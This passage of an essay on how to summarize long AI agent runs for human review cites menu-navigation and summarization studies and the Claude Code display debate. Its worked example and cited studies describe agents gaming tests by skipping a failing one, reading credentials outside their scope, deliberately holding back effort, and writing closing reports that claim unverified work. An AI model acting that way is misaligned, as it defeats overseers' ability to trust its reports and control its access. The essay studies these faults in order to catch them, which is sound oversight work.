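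Miller and Remington (2004), in *Modeling Information Navigation*, set out to explain why the web result disagreed with the menu results. They simulated a user who reads links one by one, follows any that look likely enough, and backs out of dead ends, and ran the simulation 10,000 times on each of the three trees. With clear labels, the 8×8×8 tree was slightly faster than the other two. When the category labels were ambiguous enough, it was the slowest, and at one setting the simulated times were 35, 43 and 62 seconds, close to the human ones. Miller and Remington also calculated that, with perfectly clear labels, two levels would be faster than three only if opening a page took more than 11.5 times as long as reading a label.

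They then tested 45 students on items from a discount department store. One group searched a three-level tree with 6 categories at the top, and another searched a two-level tree with 37. On the tasks that needed the fewest clicks, participants took 12.4 seconds with three levels and 16.6 with two. On the tasks that needed the most, they took 147.4 seconds with three levels and 98.9 with two. Sorting tasks by clicks defines difficulty by the outcome, but items that the researchers had rated in advance showed the same pattern where the difference was significant. Finding a birdbath, which had clear labels, took 10.3 seconds in the three-level tree and 45.1 in the two-level one. Finding a tripod grill, which could be under camping or cooking, took 147.8 seconds in the three-level tree and 92.4 in the two-level one.

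In another of Miller and Remington's simulations, the lowest level was ambiguous too, and 8×8×8 was fastest at every degree of ambiguity, which complicates the case for breadth. In an agent run, the lowest level is the trace. If the agent read a credentials file outside the project folder, a reviewer who reaches that step can easily recognise the problem. A subtle change to a scoring function may be harder to recognise, and the reviewer then has to open and inspect several candidates, which is slow in a long list.

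### Keeping the rest of the tree in view

When a reviewer opens a line, the interface can replace the list or keep it on the screen. *Comparing Fisheye and Full-Zoom Techniques for Navigation of Hierarchically Clustered Networks* (Schaffer, Zuo and colleagues, 1993) tested both options on a simulated telephone network of 154 nodes in 39 clusters, four levels deep. The full-zoom view filled the screen with the cluster the user opened. The *fisheye* view enlarged that cluster and shrank everything else, so the surroundings stayed visible. Twenty computer scientists and students used both views to find a broken line and reroute the connection around it, with a different task for each view.

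People finished in 102 seconds with the fisheye view and 161 with full zoom, and they opened 6.3 clusters instead of 10.9. The success rates of 80% and 60% didn't differ significantly. The whole gain came from the repair, where people had to see how neighbouring clusters connected. Finding the break took about 4.5 operations with either view, close to the minimum of 4, because the display marked the break in red at every level. Agent summaries rarely mark faults this way, so the experiment provides little evidence about finding an unmarked fault. It does suggest that once reviewers have found a suspicious step, they will understand it faster if the neighbouring segments are still on the screen.

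Keeping everything visible can also backfire. *Expandable indexes vs. sequential menus for searching hierarchies* (Zaphiris, Shneiderman and Norman, 2002) compared lists that expand in place, as most layered summaries do, with menus that show one level at a time. Twenty-one people searched 457 industry categories, seven at each depth.

| Levels | Expanding in place | One level at a time |
|---|---|---|
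| 2 | 39.6 s | 35.6 s |
| 3 | 46.7 s | 34.9 s |
| 4 | 65.8 s | 41.1 s |

The researchers had expected the expanding list to perform best. They think it did worse because the window showed only 20 lines, so the opened list pushed its own context out of view. They recommend expandable lists only for two or three levels. The fisheye view kept the context visible by shrinking it to fit. A text summary can do something similar by keeping the parent lines fixed at the top of the window and folding the other branches. Without these changes, even one opened path in the three-level version of the invented run takes up 32 lines.

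### What carries over to agent runs

The participants in these studies knew what they were looking for. Larson and Czerwinski left the name of each target on paper beside the computer. A developer tracing the refund failure is in much the same position, so the formula and the experiments are a fair guide for that job.

A reviewer who doesn't know whether the run contains a fault can't tell when they have taken a wrong turn. A menu user looking for a birdbath among the sporting goods knows to go back, but a reviewer who opens phase 10, reads ten ordinary steps in its seventh group and closes the summary never learns about step 902. This reviewer doesn't recover by starting again, so $q^d$ is closer to their chance of finding the fault at all, and each extra level hurts them more than it hurts a menu user.

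Such a reviewer may do better to read a whole level than to follow one path. In the invented run, reading the 12 phase lines and all 120 group lines would take about nine minutes, including opening the phases. The reviewer would not read the 1,200 steps, but a wrong guess at the top level would not cause them to miss a group.

The list lengths don't transfer directly to summaries either, because a menu label is a few words and a summary line is usually a sentence. At a quarter of a second each, 32 labels take 8 seconds to read. At 4 seconds each, 32 summary lines take more than two minutes. In *Time Stress Effects on Two Menu Selection Systems* (1987), Wallace, Anderson and Shneiderman found that time pressure slowed inexperienced users and increased their errors, and that a broad, shallow menu was faster than a narrow, deep one. According to Zaphiris and colleagues, time pressure increased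 errors by 96%.

### Choosing the numbers

A workable rule is to use the fewest levels that keep every list to about 15 lines, counting the trace as a level. Runs of up to about 225 steps then need two levels, runs of up to about 3,400 need three, and longer runs need four. Under this rule, the invented run still has three levels, and most of the runs on hard software tasks described earlier need only two. A run of 4,000 tool calls would have four levels, with about eight lines in each list.

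The limit of 15 lines per list is a judgement that no experiment has tested on agent runs. A list of that length takes a minute to read, fits on one screen, and is close to the 16 top-level categories in Larson and Czerwinski's fastest tree. The formula would favour shorter lists and more levels, but it doesn't account for reviewers who follow the wrong branch and never notice.

The run's natural phases should set the number of lines, even when the arithmetic suggests a different number. Miller and Remington advise designers to choose the clearest labels over the ideal number of links. A run with nine natural phases should have nine top-level lines, even if they are uneven. If a list would come to 20 lines, grouping them under headings is better than adding another level. The breakdowns by subgoal and by resource can share the top level this way, each under its own heading.

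A team can replace the invented values with measured ones by timing a few reviewers as they look for known steps. If the reviewers choose the right line less than about three times in four, a four-level summary should probably lose a level. Rewriting the lines may help more than removing a level, since a simple average of label ratings accounted for 58% of the variation in search times in Miller and Remington's study.

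## Writing each level so that problems survive the summarizing

A person or, more often, a language model has to write the 12 phase lines and 120 group lines in the invented run's tree. If the line for steps 701 to 800 reads "Fixed the tests that broke after the upgrade", a reviewer has little reason to open it, even if the software divided the run well. A line's *retention* is the probability that it still shows a sign of a problem beneath it. Retention limits how often reviewers open the right line, and it depends heavily on what the model reads before writing. The model can write the levels from the bottom up, from the top down, or use the trace to write each level separately.

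To compare token counts, assume that a step averages 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and a summary line 40. The whole trace is then 600,000 tokens long.

### Bottom-up

The model reads each group of ten steps and writes one line about it. After writing all 120 group lines, it reads them ten at a time and writes one phase line for each ten, 12 in all. It reads the trace once, plus 4,800 tokens of its own group lines, and never reads more than about 5,000 tokens at a time.

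Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used this procedure at OpenAI to summarize whole novels with models that could read only 2,048 tokens at once. They split each book into about 200 passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarized each passage. It then summarized those summaries, 10 to 13 at a time, and repeated this until one summary remained. Each round generally shortened the text five- to tenfold. The model also saw earlier summaries from the same level, to keep the story continuous.

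Human readers rated summaries of 40 popular books from 2020. More than 5% of the best large model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average the human-written ones were significantly better. The model's whole-book summaries also scored well below its summaries at individual stages, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors adding up from level to level. At each stage, raters compared a summary only with the text the model had just read, so a summary could score well while repeating a mistake from a lower level.

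Some of the mistakes came from reading passages in isolation. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries would miss themes built from details each too minor for a chapter summary, such as small signs of growing resentment. If an agent widened its own permissions slightly in each of six phases, a summary could miss the pattern in the same way.

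Bottom-up writing cannot restore what a lower level dropped. Imagine two versions of the invented run. In one, the agent repairs the refund code at step 731, and in the other it marks the test as skipped. Suppose the model writes "Resolved failures in the refund tests" in both cases, and the other nine group lines are the same. Its input for the phase line is then identical in the two runs, so no instruction at that level, however careful, can help it tell them apart. If $r_1$ is the probability that the group line keeps a sign of the fault, and $r_2$ the probability that the phase line keeps it when the group line has it, retention at the top is

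$$r_{\text{top}} = r_1 r_2 \le r_1$$

With 0.8 for both, the top level retains the fault 64% of the time.

A running summary, which the model rewrites as it moves through the trace, compounds these losses. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory for agents, includes a method in which the model reads 5,000 tokens of the trace together with its previous summary and writes a new one. The paper calls this method inherently lossy. In the invented run, a sign of fault A would have to survive 46 rewritings after the model first recorded it. Even if each rewriting kept it 99% of the time, its chance of reaching the end would be only 63%. *PRInTS* (2025), a method for scoring the steps of search agents, updates its summary at every step. On this run, that would mean 469 rewritings and, at the same 99% rate, a chance below 1%.

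### Top-down

Here the model reads the whole trace, writes the 12 phase lines, and expands each one by returning to that phase's raw steps. Expanding all 12 means reading the trace twice, or 1.2 million tokens. A system that expands only on request reads another 50,000 tokens for each phase the reviewer opens. Writing the overview is the hard part, because the model has to take in 600,000 tokens at once.

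*Hierarchical Summarization* (Christensen, Soderland and colleagues, 2014) introduced layered summaries of this kind for large collections of news. Its system, SUMMA, took 300 articles on a topic, such as the 1998 bombings of two US embassies, grouped their sentences by date in up to three levels, and then filled in the summaries from the top down. SUMMA selected sentences from the articles instead of writing new ones, even at the top level. Each sentence in an upper summary represented one group below it, and clicking the sentence opened that group's summary.

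When paid online workers compared SUMMA with a flat summary of the same total length, 92% preferred SUMMA. When they compared it with a timeline, 76% did. But readers learned no more from SUMMA than from the flat summary. Workers read for three minutes and wrote down what they had learned, and other workers judged the descriptions in pairs. The judges preferred the SUMMA reader's description in 40% of pairs and the flat-summary reader's in 38%. When SUMMA was compared with timelines, they preferred the SUMMA reader's description in 58% of pairs and the timeline reader's in 25%.

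Christensen and colleagues also checked how far down a reader had to go to find the important events in a story.

| Events mentioned by this level | Top level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three main events | 63% | 81% | 96% |
| The five main secondary events | 27% | 51% | 76% |

The main events were missing from the top level more than a third of the time, even though hundreds of articles repeat them. SUMMA gave higher scores to sentences whose words were frequent in their group, and such a rule would give a low score to a fault that occurs only once in a run.

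A summary can also fail to match the more detailed one beneath it. One of the researchers rated how well each sentence matched the summary beneath it, on a scale of one to five, and the averages were 3.8 for the top level and 3.4 for the next. Sometimes the upper sentence contained a minor fact that the lower summary left out. A language model expanding its own overview may instead make the details fit the overview too closely. If it has to supply the details of "Fixed the tests that broke after the upgrade", it will look for fixes and may list a marker that skips a test as one of them.

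### Separately from the trace

The model can also write both levels directly from the steps, reading ten steps for each group line and a hundred for each phase line. This also takes 1.2 million tokens, but the largest single reading is 50,000. A fault that one level omits can still appear in the other.

The levels may then contradict each other. If a phase line mentions a skipped test and no group line does, the reviewer has to search 100 steps or decide that the phase line was wrong. The top level may not keep more problems either, since a sentence about 100 raw steps has to leave out more than a sentence about ten. With the invented values above, writing the levels separately beats writing them bottom-up only if the model keeps the fault more than 64% of the time when it summarizes 100 raw steps.

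| Way of writing | Text read for both levels | Largest single reading | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 605,000 tokens | 5,000 | The phase line can't contain what the group line dropped |
| Top-down | 1,200,000, or 650,000 if the reviewer opens one phase | 600,000 | The overview influences what the model looks for below it |
| Separately | 1,200,000 | 50,000 | The levels contradict each other |

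### Passing evidence upward

A compromise is to write from the bottom up but give the model some of the original text whenever it merges summaries. Repeated merging can amplify claims that a model has made up, so *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tested this approach on US court documents and novels. The best version selected key sentences from the source, about as much text as the summaries themselves, and passed both the sentences and the summaries up to the next level. In the invented run, this would add only about 5,000 tokens.

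In a hand check of the summaries of one novel, 72.7% of claims were correct with the added sentences, against 59.1% for plain merging. Those percentages would fit 16 and 13 correct claims out of 22, so the difference may be three claims. An automatic comparison with expert-written summaries of 194 novels also showed a gain, though a smaller one, from 42.2 to 45.6 out of 100 for the larger model. Passing up the source sentences without the summaries did worse, with 48.8% of claims correct in the hand check, and the resulting summaries often dwelt on casual dialogue and scene descriptions.

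*CyberEvolver* (2026), a system for cybersecurity agents, preserves evidence at the lowest level. The summarizing model can mark an observation as important, and a program then appends its text word for word.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-level summaries Anthropic uses to watch for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. A model condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens, then writes a report on hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, citing representative interactions. Staff compared the interaction summaries with the originals and rated 96% at least "Mostly" accurate and 98% at least "Mostly" complete.

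The upper level was harder to measure. When a reviewer agreed that a report pointed to a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This catches false alarms, but a report that left out a harm would not have prompted anyone to read further.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar structure for agents to read: a report on each task, an overview of all the reports, and the raw traces for checking claims. An agent used it to improve another agent's tools and surrounding software, which raised the second agent's success rate on terminal tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from the layers.

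### How little the agent's closing report covers

The cheapest top level is the report the agent writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of the work such reports cover in 5,851 real coding sessions with 355,942 tool calls. A model split each closing report into claims. A program then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, by file name or command where it could, and a model decided slightly more than half of the cases. *Omission* is the share of actions that no claim matched:

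$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{actions matched by a claim}}{\text{all actions in the log}}$$

Mean omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with both records, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven on average. In another test, a model tried to list the types of action in the session, such as reads, edits and commands, from the report alone. Its list had an F1 score of 0.20 out of 1 against the real log.

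Both numbers make the reports look worse than they are. The median report had four claims and the median session had 59 actions. Each claim can match only one action, so four claims can cover at most 7% of the actions. "Renamed the function in all 30 files" is a good summary of 30 edits, but it counts as a match for one. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a reviewer can't treat a report that omits many actions as a sign of a bad run.

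The same model also judged whether the log supported each claim, but this check failed validation. A person judged 99 of the claims without seeing the model's verdicts, and the two agreed on 56% of them, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.185. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the person only 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims, which they treat as a lower bound. A team that uses a model to check summary lines against the trace should expect similar leniency until it has tested that model.

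One rejected claim was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run a test. Another was that the agent had pushed changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push.

The study also found that the further a session departed from the agent's stated plan, the more its closing report resembled the plan rather than the log. The correlation is strong (0.55), but the study's index probably inflates it. The index subtracts the report's overlap with the log from its overlap with the plan. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the index can't be positive. Its maximum possible value rises as the plan and log diverge. Even if the correlation is inflated, a summarizer shouldn't use the closing report as evidence that a planned integration check took place.

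### What must reach the top on its own line

Summary lines tend to leave out the step that differs from its neighbours, and some prompts make this worse. *ReInAgent* (2025), a paper on phone-operating agents, has its summarizer leave out specific actions. This is sensible for a progress note but not for a review.

Six kinds of event should therefore never share a line with ordinary steps. The model that writes each group line should also return a list of these events with their step numbers, and a program should copy the lists to the top level without rewriting them. A model then has only one chance to miss an event, or none if a program can find the event directly in the trace. The table's examples are the three faults and, in the other rows, events from other imagined runs.

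| Event | How to find it | Line at the top level |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | A program searches for commands such as forced pushes and recursive deletes | "Deleted the folder of uploaded images (step 412)" |
| Refused permission | A program searches for denials by the user or the system | "User refused a system-wide install; agent installed a private copy (steps 88–90)" |
| Resource outside the task | A program compares paths, hosts and accounts with those the instruction allows | "Read 1 file outside the project folder (step 902)" |
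| Failure worked around | A model looks for errors that ended because the agent changed or bypassed the check | "Marked a failing refund test as skipped (step 731)" |
| Something sought and not found | A model looks for empty searches followed by a guess | "Found no documentation for the payment settings; guessed two values (steps 233–236)" |
| Required check not run | A model lists the checks in the instruction, and a program searches the commands for each | "Integration check: found no step that ran it" |

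Irreversible actions are rare enough to list in the top level. In the coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's search patterns matched 1,148 such commands, or 0.3% of all actions. At that rate, a run of 1,200 steps would have about four. Refusals can be more repetitive. Forty refusals of the same command can share one line with a count, because they are the same event, but the summary shouldn't fold them into a line about installing packages.

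Anything the agent failed to find needs its own line in the summary, because the agent often has to guess instead, and the guess looks like any other edit. Some recent prompts for summarizing runs tell the model to report these gaps. *GenMem* (2026) has separate fields for decisive steps, signs of failure and weak evidence, and forbids the model to describe a procedure when the run contains only an answer. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) has the model return a flag when the evidence is insufficient.

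No fixed list will cover every problem. Sumers and colleagues told their summarizer to flag clearly harmful use even if it wasn't in the specification, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the specification hadn't explicitly covered. A summarizer for agent runs could have a category for anything else that departs from the instruction.

### Counts, descriptions and the agent's own labels

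A line such as "✓ Fixed 15 tests" mixes a status mark, a description and a number, and the reviewer can't tell where any of them came from. A program should compute such numbers from the trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found closing reports with claims like "modified 39 files" in sessions whose logs showed only a handful of edits.

Counts can also expose a fault that the prose leaves out. Suppose the invented application has 412 tests.

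| Test run | Passed | Failed | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last run before step 731 | 411 | 1 | 0 |
| First run after step 731 | 411 | 0 | 1 |

If these counts appear beside the line for phase 8, the reviewer can see that the number of passing tests did not change.

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) applies the same separation to large collections of traces. Its agents use code to compute how common a pattern is across all the traces, and each finding includes that figure and the IDs of the supporting traces. Many of the figures count labels that a model assigned, so wrong labels can make a figure wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

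The agent's own status labels need an attribution, such as "Agent's status: completed", because a reviewer can easily mistake a tick mark for the result of a check. Automated scores can also mislead. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a secondary account of a document by the company, describes agents that wrote in a shared notebook that they had decided to hold back effort. People noticed this only after three days because the scores looked normal.

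### Linking each line to its steps

Every line needs a link to the steps it covers. At the phase level, the range of steps spans 100, so each important claim should also have the number of the step that supports it. For a claim about an outcome, such as passing tests, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking to the action that verified it and marking the claim if there is no such action.

Step numbers work better as citations than the long random identifiers that tracing software often assigns, since Manglik and colleagues saw fewer invented references with short identifiers. A program can confirm that a cited step exists, lies within the segment, and contains the file or command named in the line. It is harder to check whether the step supports the line. Ou and Lapata found it difficult to get accurate citations from their models, and citation was the least effective of their three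 ways of choosing supporting passages.

### Weak and strong lines for the three faults

The weak lines below are the sort a model might write if nobody tells it what to preserve. None of them is false.

| Fault and level | Weak line | Strong line |
|---|---|---|
| A, phase 8 | Fixed the tests that broke after the upgrade | Got the test suite to report no failures: fixed 14 tests, skipped 1 refund test (step 731) |
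| A, group 4 | Resolved failures in the refund tests | Fixed 2 of 3 failing refund tests; marked the third as skipped (step 731) |
| A, step 731 | Edited the refund tests | Added a skip marker to a refund test that was failing |
| B, phase 10 | Updated the database settings | Updated the database settings; read 1 file outside the project folder (step 902) |
| B, group 1 | Looked up the database address and edited the settings | Read a credentials file in the home folder (step 902), then edited the database settings (step 903) |
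| B, step 902 | Looked up the database address | Read `~/.db-credentials`, outside the project folder |
| C, phase 12 | Verified the upgrade and reported completion | Ran the test suite and reported completion; found no integration check in steps 1–1,200 |
| C, last group | Final checks and report | Wrote the final report, which does not mention the integration check |
| C, step 1,200 | Reported that the task is complete | Reported that the upgrade is complete and the test suite shows no failures |

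The weak lines mostly describe what the agent was trying to achieve, while the strong ones name what it did, to which file or test, and at which step. The strong lines are also neutral: "marked as skipped" lets the reviewer decide whether the skip was reasonable, and "found no integration check" leaves open that the agent ran it under another name. The strong lines are longer, but most phases have nothing exceptional to report and need only a short description.

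These rules work less well for a fault that looks like ordinary work, such as the altered scoring function in the benchmark by Sun and colleagues. The change causes no error and touches no forbidden file, so none of the six categories is sure to include it. A reviewer who knows the requirements could spot the fault from "Replaced exact matching with semantic similarity in the scoring function" but not from "Updated the scoring function." At the group level, a summarizer can describe the behaviour before and after each edit. The 850 steps of the invented run that touch source and test files would produce far too many of these descriptions for the top level, so a reviewer would have to drill down to find this fault.

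## Choosing what is visible before anything is expanded

Even if a model writes each line well, a designer has to decide how much the reviewer sees before expanding anything. Many reviewers may never expand a line, so the default view is the only summary they see. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal, argued publicly with its makers about what the default view should show.

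### "Read 3 files"

Claude Code used to print the path of each file the agent read and each pattern it searched for. After Anthropic released version 2.1.20 on 27 January 2026, users began to see lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern" instead, and had to press Ctrl+O to see the details. The only item about these lines under that version in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) covers their tense ("Reading" while the agent works, "Read" when it has finished) and doesn't explain where the paths went.

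Users objected on GitHub. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, replied that the change let people focus on code changes and command output, and suggested trying it for a few days. In February he defended it at greater length on Hacker News. He wrote that when Claude Code launched, its model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, whereas Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes, hours or days. Users had told the team that the output was overwhelming, and a terminal has one font size and little room. Cherny named progressive disclosure as the principle behind the change. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before its release, and he wrote that most users preferred it, though he gave no figures.

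The people who objected mostly wanted to be able to interrupt the agent. One developer wrote that seeing the file names had often let them stop it and supply missing context, which saved thousands of tokens. Another, the chief technology officer of a company with a large shared codebase, said that files containing the word "payment" can belong to different parts of the business, so they check in the first three seconds whether the agent is reading the right ones, then turn to another session. But a developer who runs five or more agents all day welcomed the quieter display because they were too slow to follow each one anyway.

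Neither side measured whether users caught more mistakes with one display or the other. Longer runs produce more noise, as Cherny argued, but an early mistake also wastes more work in them. An agent that opens the wrong folder in its third step wastes about a dozen steps in a median session and over a thousand in the invented run. Showing the few names that would reveal the mistake therefore becomes more useful as runs get longer.

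The new default also suited some purposes better than others. It kept edits visible, so a developer approving the invented upgrade would still have seen, among the other edits, the one that marked the refund test as skipped. But the credentials read would have been shown only as part of a count, hiding the one line that mattered to an auditor.

### A new meaning for verbose mode

Cherny left the names out of the default view. Instead, his team changed an existing setting, verbose mode, which had shown nearly everything, including the model's reasoning and the full output of subagents. It now showed the file paths without most of the rest, and users pressed Ctrl+O to see the fuller output. A user who wanted the old default display could turn on verbose mode once in the settings.

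This gave people roughly what they had asked for, but under a name that suggested the opposite. When Cherny pointed users to verbose mode, several replied that they wanted only the paths, not verbose output. One of them suggested that a new name would have caused less confusion, and Cherny agreed that the team probably should have renamed the mode.

Both controls also change the level of detail for the whole transcript, much as switching tabs does in *AgentGUI*. One user found it hard to keep their place when switching to verbose mode to check a single output. Another pressed Ctrl+O and saw details for only the last four messages, with the rest behind a second key combination. Cherny said Ctrl+O had once shown all messages, but many terminals were too slow to draw them, and he promised to raise the limit. A layered summary should avoid both problems by expanding one line at a time, in place.

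On 17 February, Anthropic changed the default slightly so that the current file or pattern appeared beneath the summary line while the agent was working on it. In April, Ctrl+O became a simple switch between the normal and verbose transcripts, with an indicator showing which one was on. But the names still disappeared when the step ended. The documentation of an unofficial patch, *Show File in Collapsed Read*, described the default in June as "Read 3 files" and pointed out that Claude Code already had the names, showed them during the step and then discarded them.

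The default had probably not changed by late 2026. Anthropic (2026) listed no additions or changes between 30 October and 10 November that affect these lines, although the release notes now collapse their longer lists of improvements and fixes.

Cursor, a competing code editor, behaved the same way in January 2026, when a user reported that file names appeared during reading and then disappeared, leaving only the word "Read". In the forum thread, *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, support staff treated this as a possible fault and suggested switching off some add-on servers.

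### Readers who cannot glance

The most serious objection came from a screen-reader user, the chief technology officer of an accessibility company, who replied to Boris Cherny on Hacker News. A screen reader speaks the text on the screen in sequence. Sighted users had lost some convenience, this person wrote, but screen-reader users can't glance at terminal output, so text that isn't spoken might as well not exist. The old display had been an accessible middle ground, but with the paths gone, the choice was between a count and verbose mode, which added subagent transcripts, reasoning and whole files to the audio.

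Cherny answered that the changed verbose mode would do what the user wanted. The user asked whether it spoke only the file paths or other text too, because more text is usually worse for someone who has to listen to it in order. The same question is a fair test of any expansion control. If each step takes four seconds to hear, opening the entire invented run produces 80 minutes of speech, opening all of phase 10 produces nearly seven minutes, and opening one group of ten steps produces 40 seconds.

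For screen reader users, what the collapsed line contains matters first. If it gives the names, they can often move on without opening it. They also need to hear how many lines an expansion will add, and to be able to open a single line without losing their place. On a web page, a developer can add the `aria-expanded` attribute to the button that opens a line, so that the screen reader can announce whether the line is open. Making the phase and group lines headings lets users jump between them. A terminal gives a screen reader mostly plain text, with little of this structure.

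The same user also complained that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both made the screen reader repeat text, and suspected that the terminal was repainting. A summary that rewrites its lines while the agent works would cause this repetition constantly. The summary should instead add new lines at the end and leave the old ones unchanged until the listener asks for an update.

### When there is nothing to expand

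Claude Code hid the file names, but Tessl, which makes a package manager for agent skills, pointed out that the underlying data was still available in verbose mode. Claude Code also saves each conversation to a folder on the user's computer, and one developer had built a small tool for reading those logs.

Codex users lost more, because Codex has encrypted the instructions that a main agent passes to its subagents since early June 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. The session history contains an unreadable string in place of the task description, and no key or setting restores the description. For a while this also affected GPT-5.5, even when developers used the switch meant to turn encryption off. By July, OpenAI had apparently made that model's instructions readable again, but the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, still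 encrypted theirs.

OpenAI hadn't explained the change. Some developers suspected that the company wanted to stop competitors from training models on the instructions. The Decoder considered privacy an equally plausible reason, since OpenAI's API already encrypts intermediate data so that the company doesn't have to store it as plain text. Either reason could justify encrypting the copy sent to OpenAI's servers, but neither obviously rules out keeping a second, readable copy on the developer's own machine, as a GitHub bug report requested.

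Losing the instruction matters most when a subagent does something wrong. Suppose the main agent in the invented run had delegated the refund tests, and the subagent had marked one as skipped. The reviewer can see the edit but not what led to it. The main agent may have asked for a repair and the subagent took a shortcut, or the main agent may have asked it to make the failures go away by any means. The developer would respond differently in each case, and only the instruction shows which one happened. The instruction is also the natural source for the summary line above the subagent's work. Without it, a model has to guess the purpose from the actions, and the reviewer can't check the guess.

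Details on demand therefore depend on a complete record that a person can read. Encryption openly makes a record unreadable, while truncation can hide parts of it without anyone noticing. Until 17 April 2026, Claude Code's transcript didn't always show a multi-line command in full if its first line was a comment, so a harmless comment could hide what the rest of the command did. Anthropic described the fix as closing a way to spoof the interface. In October, Anthropic went further for blocked actions. Users can no longer approve one from the list of recently blocked calls unless they can read it in full, even if the only obstacle is a terminal window that is too short.

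A layered summary could apply the same rule to its own lines. Before showing the top level, a program can follow every link down to the trace and look for cut-off text and encrypted fields. Where it finds either, the line above should read something like "Instruction to the subagent: encrypted, not readable", so that the reviewer doesn't mistake the gap for an ordinary collapsed detail.

It is less clear whether the model's reasoning should be visible by default. In May 2026, developers at workshops in London complained that recent versions of Claude Code no longer showed text describing the model's reasoning, according to a Bloomberg column cited in Futurism's *Black Box AI*. Some Hacker News users had relied on that text to catch wrong assumptions early. Without it, a reviewer can still tell what the agent did if the record of commands, edits and reads is complete.

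### Setting the default

Much of the dispute over Claude Code came from using one display for both people who watch a run and people who review it later. Someone watching can still stop the agent and wants to know whether it has started in the right place. File names matter most to them in the first few steps, and again after the agent changes its plan or enters a new folder. A display could show full names at those moments and counts in between, although nobody seems to have tested this. Someone reviewing the run later can't interrupt it and needs to see anything unusual, wherever it happened. File names that disappear after each step help only people who were watching at the time.

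Names are usually worth the space for later review. The table shows how steps 901 to 903 of the invented run would appear at three levels of detail.

| Display | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Counts | Read 2 files; edited 1 file |
| Names | Read 2 files (`config/database.yml`, `~/.db-credentials`); edited `config/database.yml` |
| Full transcript | The contents of both files, including the password, and the changed lines |

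Listing the file names makes the line longer but reveals the problem. The full transcript reveals it too, but also shows a password to everyone who reviews the run. A count can help when it is unexpectedly high, such as "Read 340 files" after a request to correct one spelling mistake. It is less clear how an ordinary count helps. A Hacker News user asked Cherny what anyone could do with the knowledge that the agent had read two files, and got no answer.

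Long lists of names need a limit. The unofficial patch prints up to three names. For longer lists, it prints only the last name and a count of the others. If the agent had read the credentials file fifth out of eight, the patch would have hidden it. A better rule is to keep the names that differ most from the rest, starting with anything outside the project folder. Shortening a path can also hide where a file is. In February, Anthropic fixed an overflow on narrow terminals by cutting text from the start of these lines, which is where a path's folder appears. A settings file from someone else's project can then look exactly like the project's own.

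The next choice is whether everybody gets the same default. Users on Hacker News asked for separate levels for reasoning, files, commands and subagents, like those programmers have for ordinary software logs. Cherny preferred to avoid overly specific settings, reasonably, since four kinds of output with three levels each make 81 combinations, most of which nobody would test. A few presets named after the reviewer's purpose, such as approval or audit, would be easier to maintain and harder to misunderstand than "verbose". No preset should hide events that need their own line at the top, such as an irreversible action or a refused permission, because the next reviewer could then miss them due to someone else's preference for a quiet screen.

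Claude Code's quietest preset, focus view, shows the user only the agent's final message. In April, Anthropic had Claude write more self-contained summaries in this view because the user sees nothing else. This probably makes the message more useful, but the agent then writes everything the user sees by default, which is risky because agents mention few of their actions in their closing reports.

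If the interface doesn't save which lines a reviewer has opened, a reviewer who returns to a long run has to find the same steps again and can't tell which lines they have already read. If it carries every opened line over to the next run, the default soon becomes the full transcript. A sensible compromise is to save, within each run, which lines the reviewer has opened and which of those they have closed again, and to carry over only the preset. The software should store this by step number so that it survives when a model rewrites the summary. A second reviewer should start from the default, since they could easily mistake lines a colleague has closed for lines nobody needed to open.

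## Highlighting steps, and what highlights do to attention

Besides showing names, the default view can point the reviewer to particular steps. Many interfaces put a *highlight*, such as a colour, icon or badge, on steps that a program or model flags as suspicious. A layered summary hides those steps at first. A red mark on step 902 would be under two closed lines, so the software has to mark those lines too. The simplest rule is to mark a line if anything beneath it is marked.

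### What a mark means at each level

Suppose a model, the *flagger*, reads every step of the invented run and flags those that look faulty. It catches 80% of faulty steps and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Only steps 731 and 902 are faulty. On average, it flags 1.6 faulty steps and 24 of the 1,198 sound ones, so about 6% of its flags are right.

A catch rate of 80% is plausible for current models. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unsupported claims in AI-written text, a prompted model found at least part of 74.9% of the 10,066 passages that people had marked. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of the misses to mistakes in the human labels. The true rate may therefore be higher, though GPT-5.4 could also be wrong.

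If the flagger wrongly flags each sound step with probability $f$, independently of the others, a line that covers $n$ sound steps gets a mark with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

For 100 steps and $f = 0.02$, this is 0.87. The table compares this flagger with one that wrongly flags only 0.1% of sound steps. A line "with a fault" covers exactly one faulty step.

| Line | Mark if sound, 2% false flags | Mark if it has a fault | Mark if sound, 0.1% false flags | Mark if it has a fault |
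|---|---|---|---|---|
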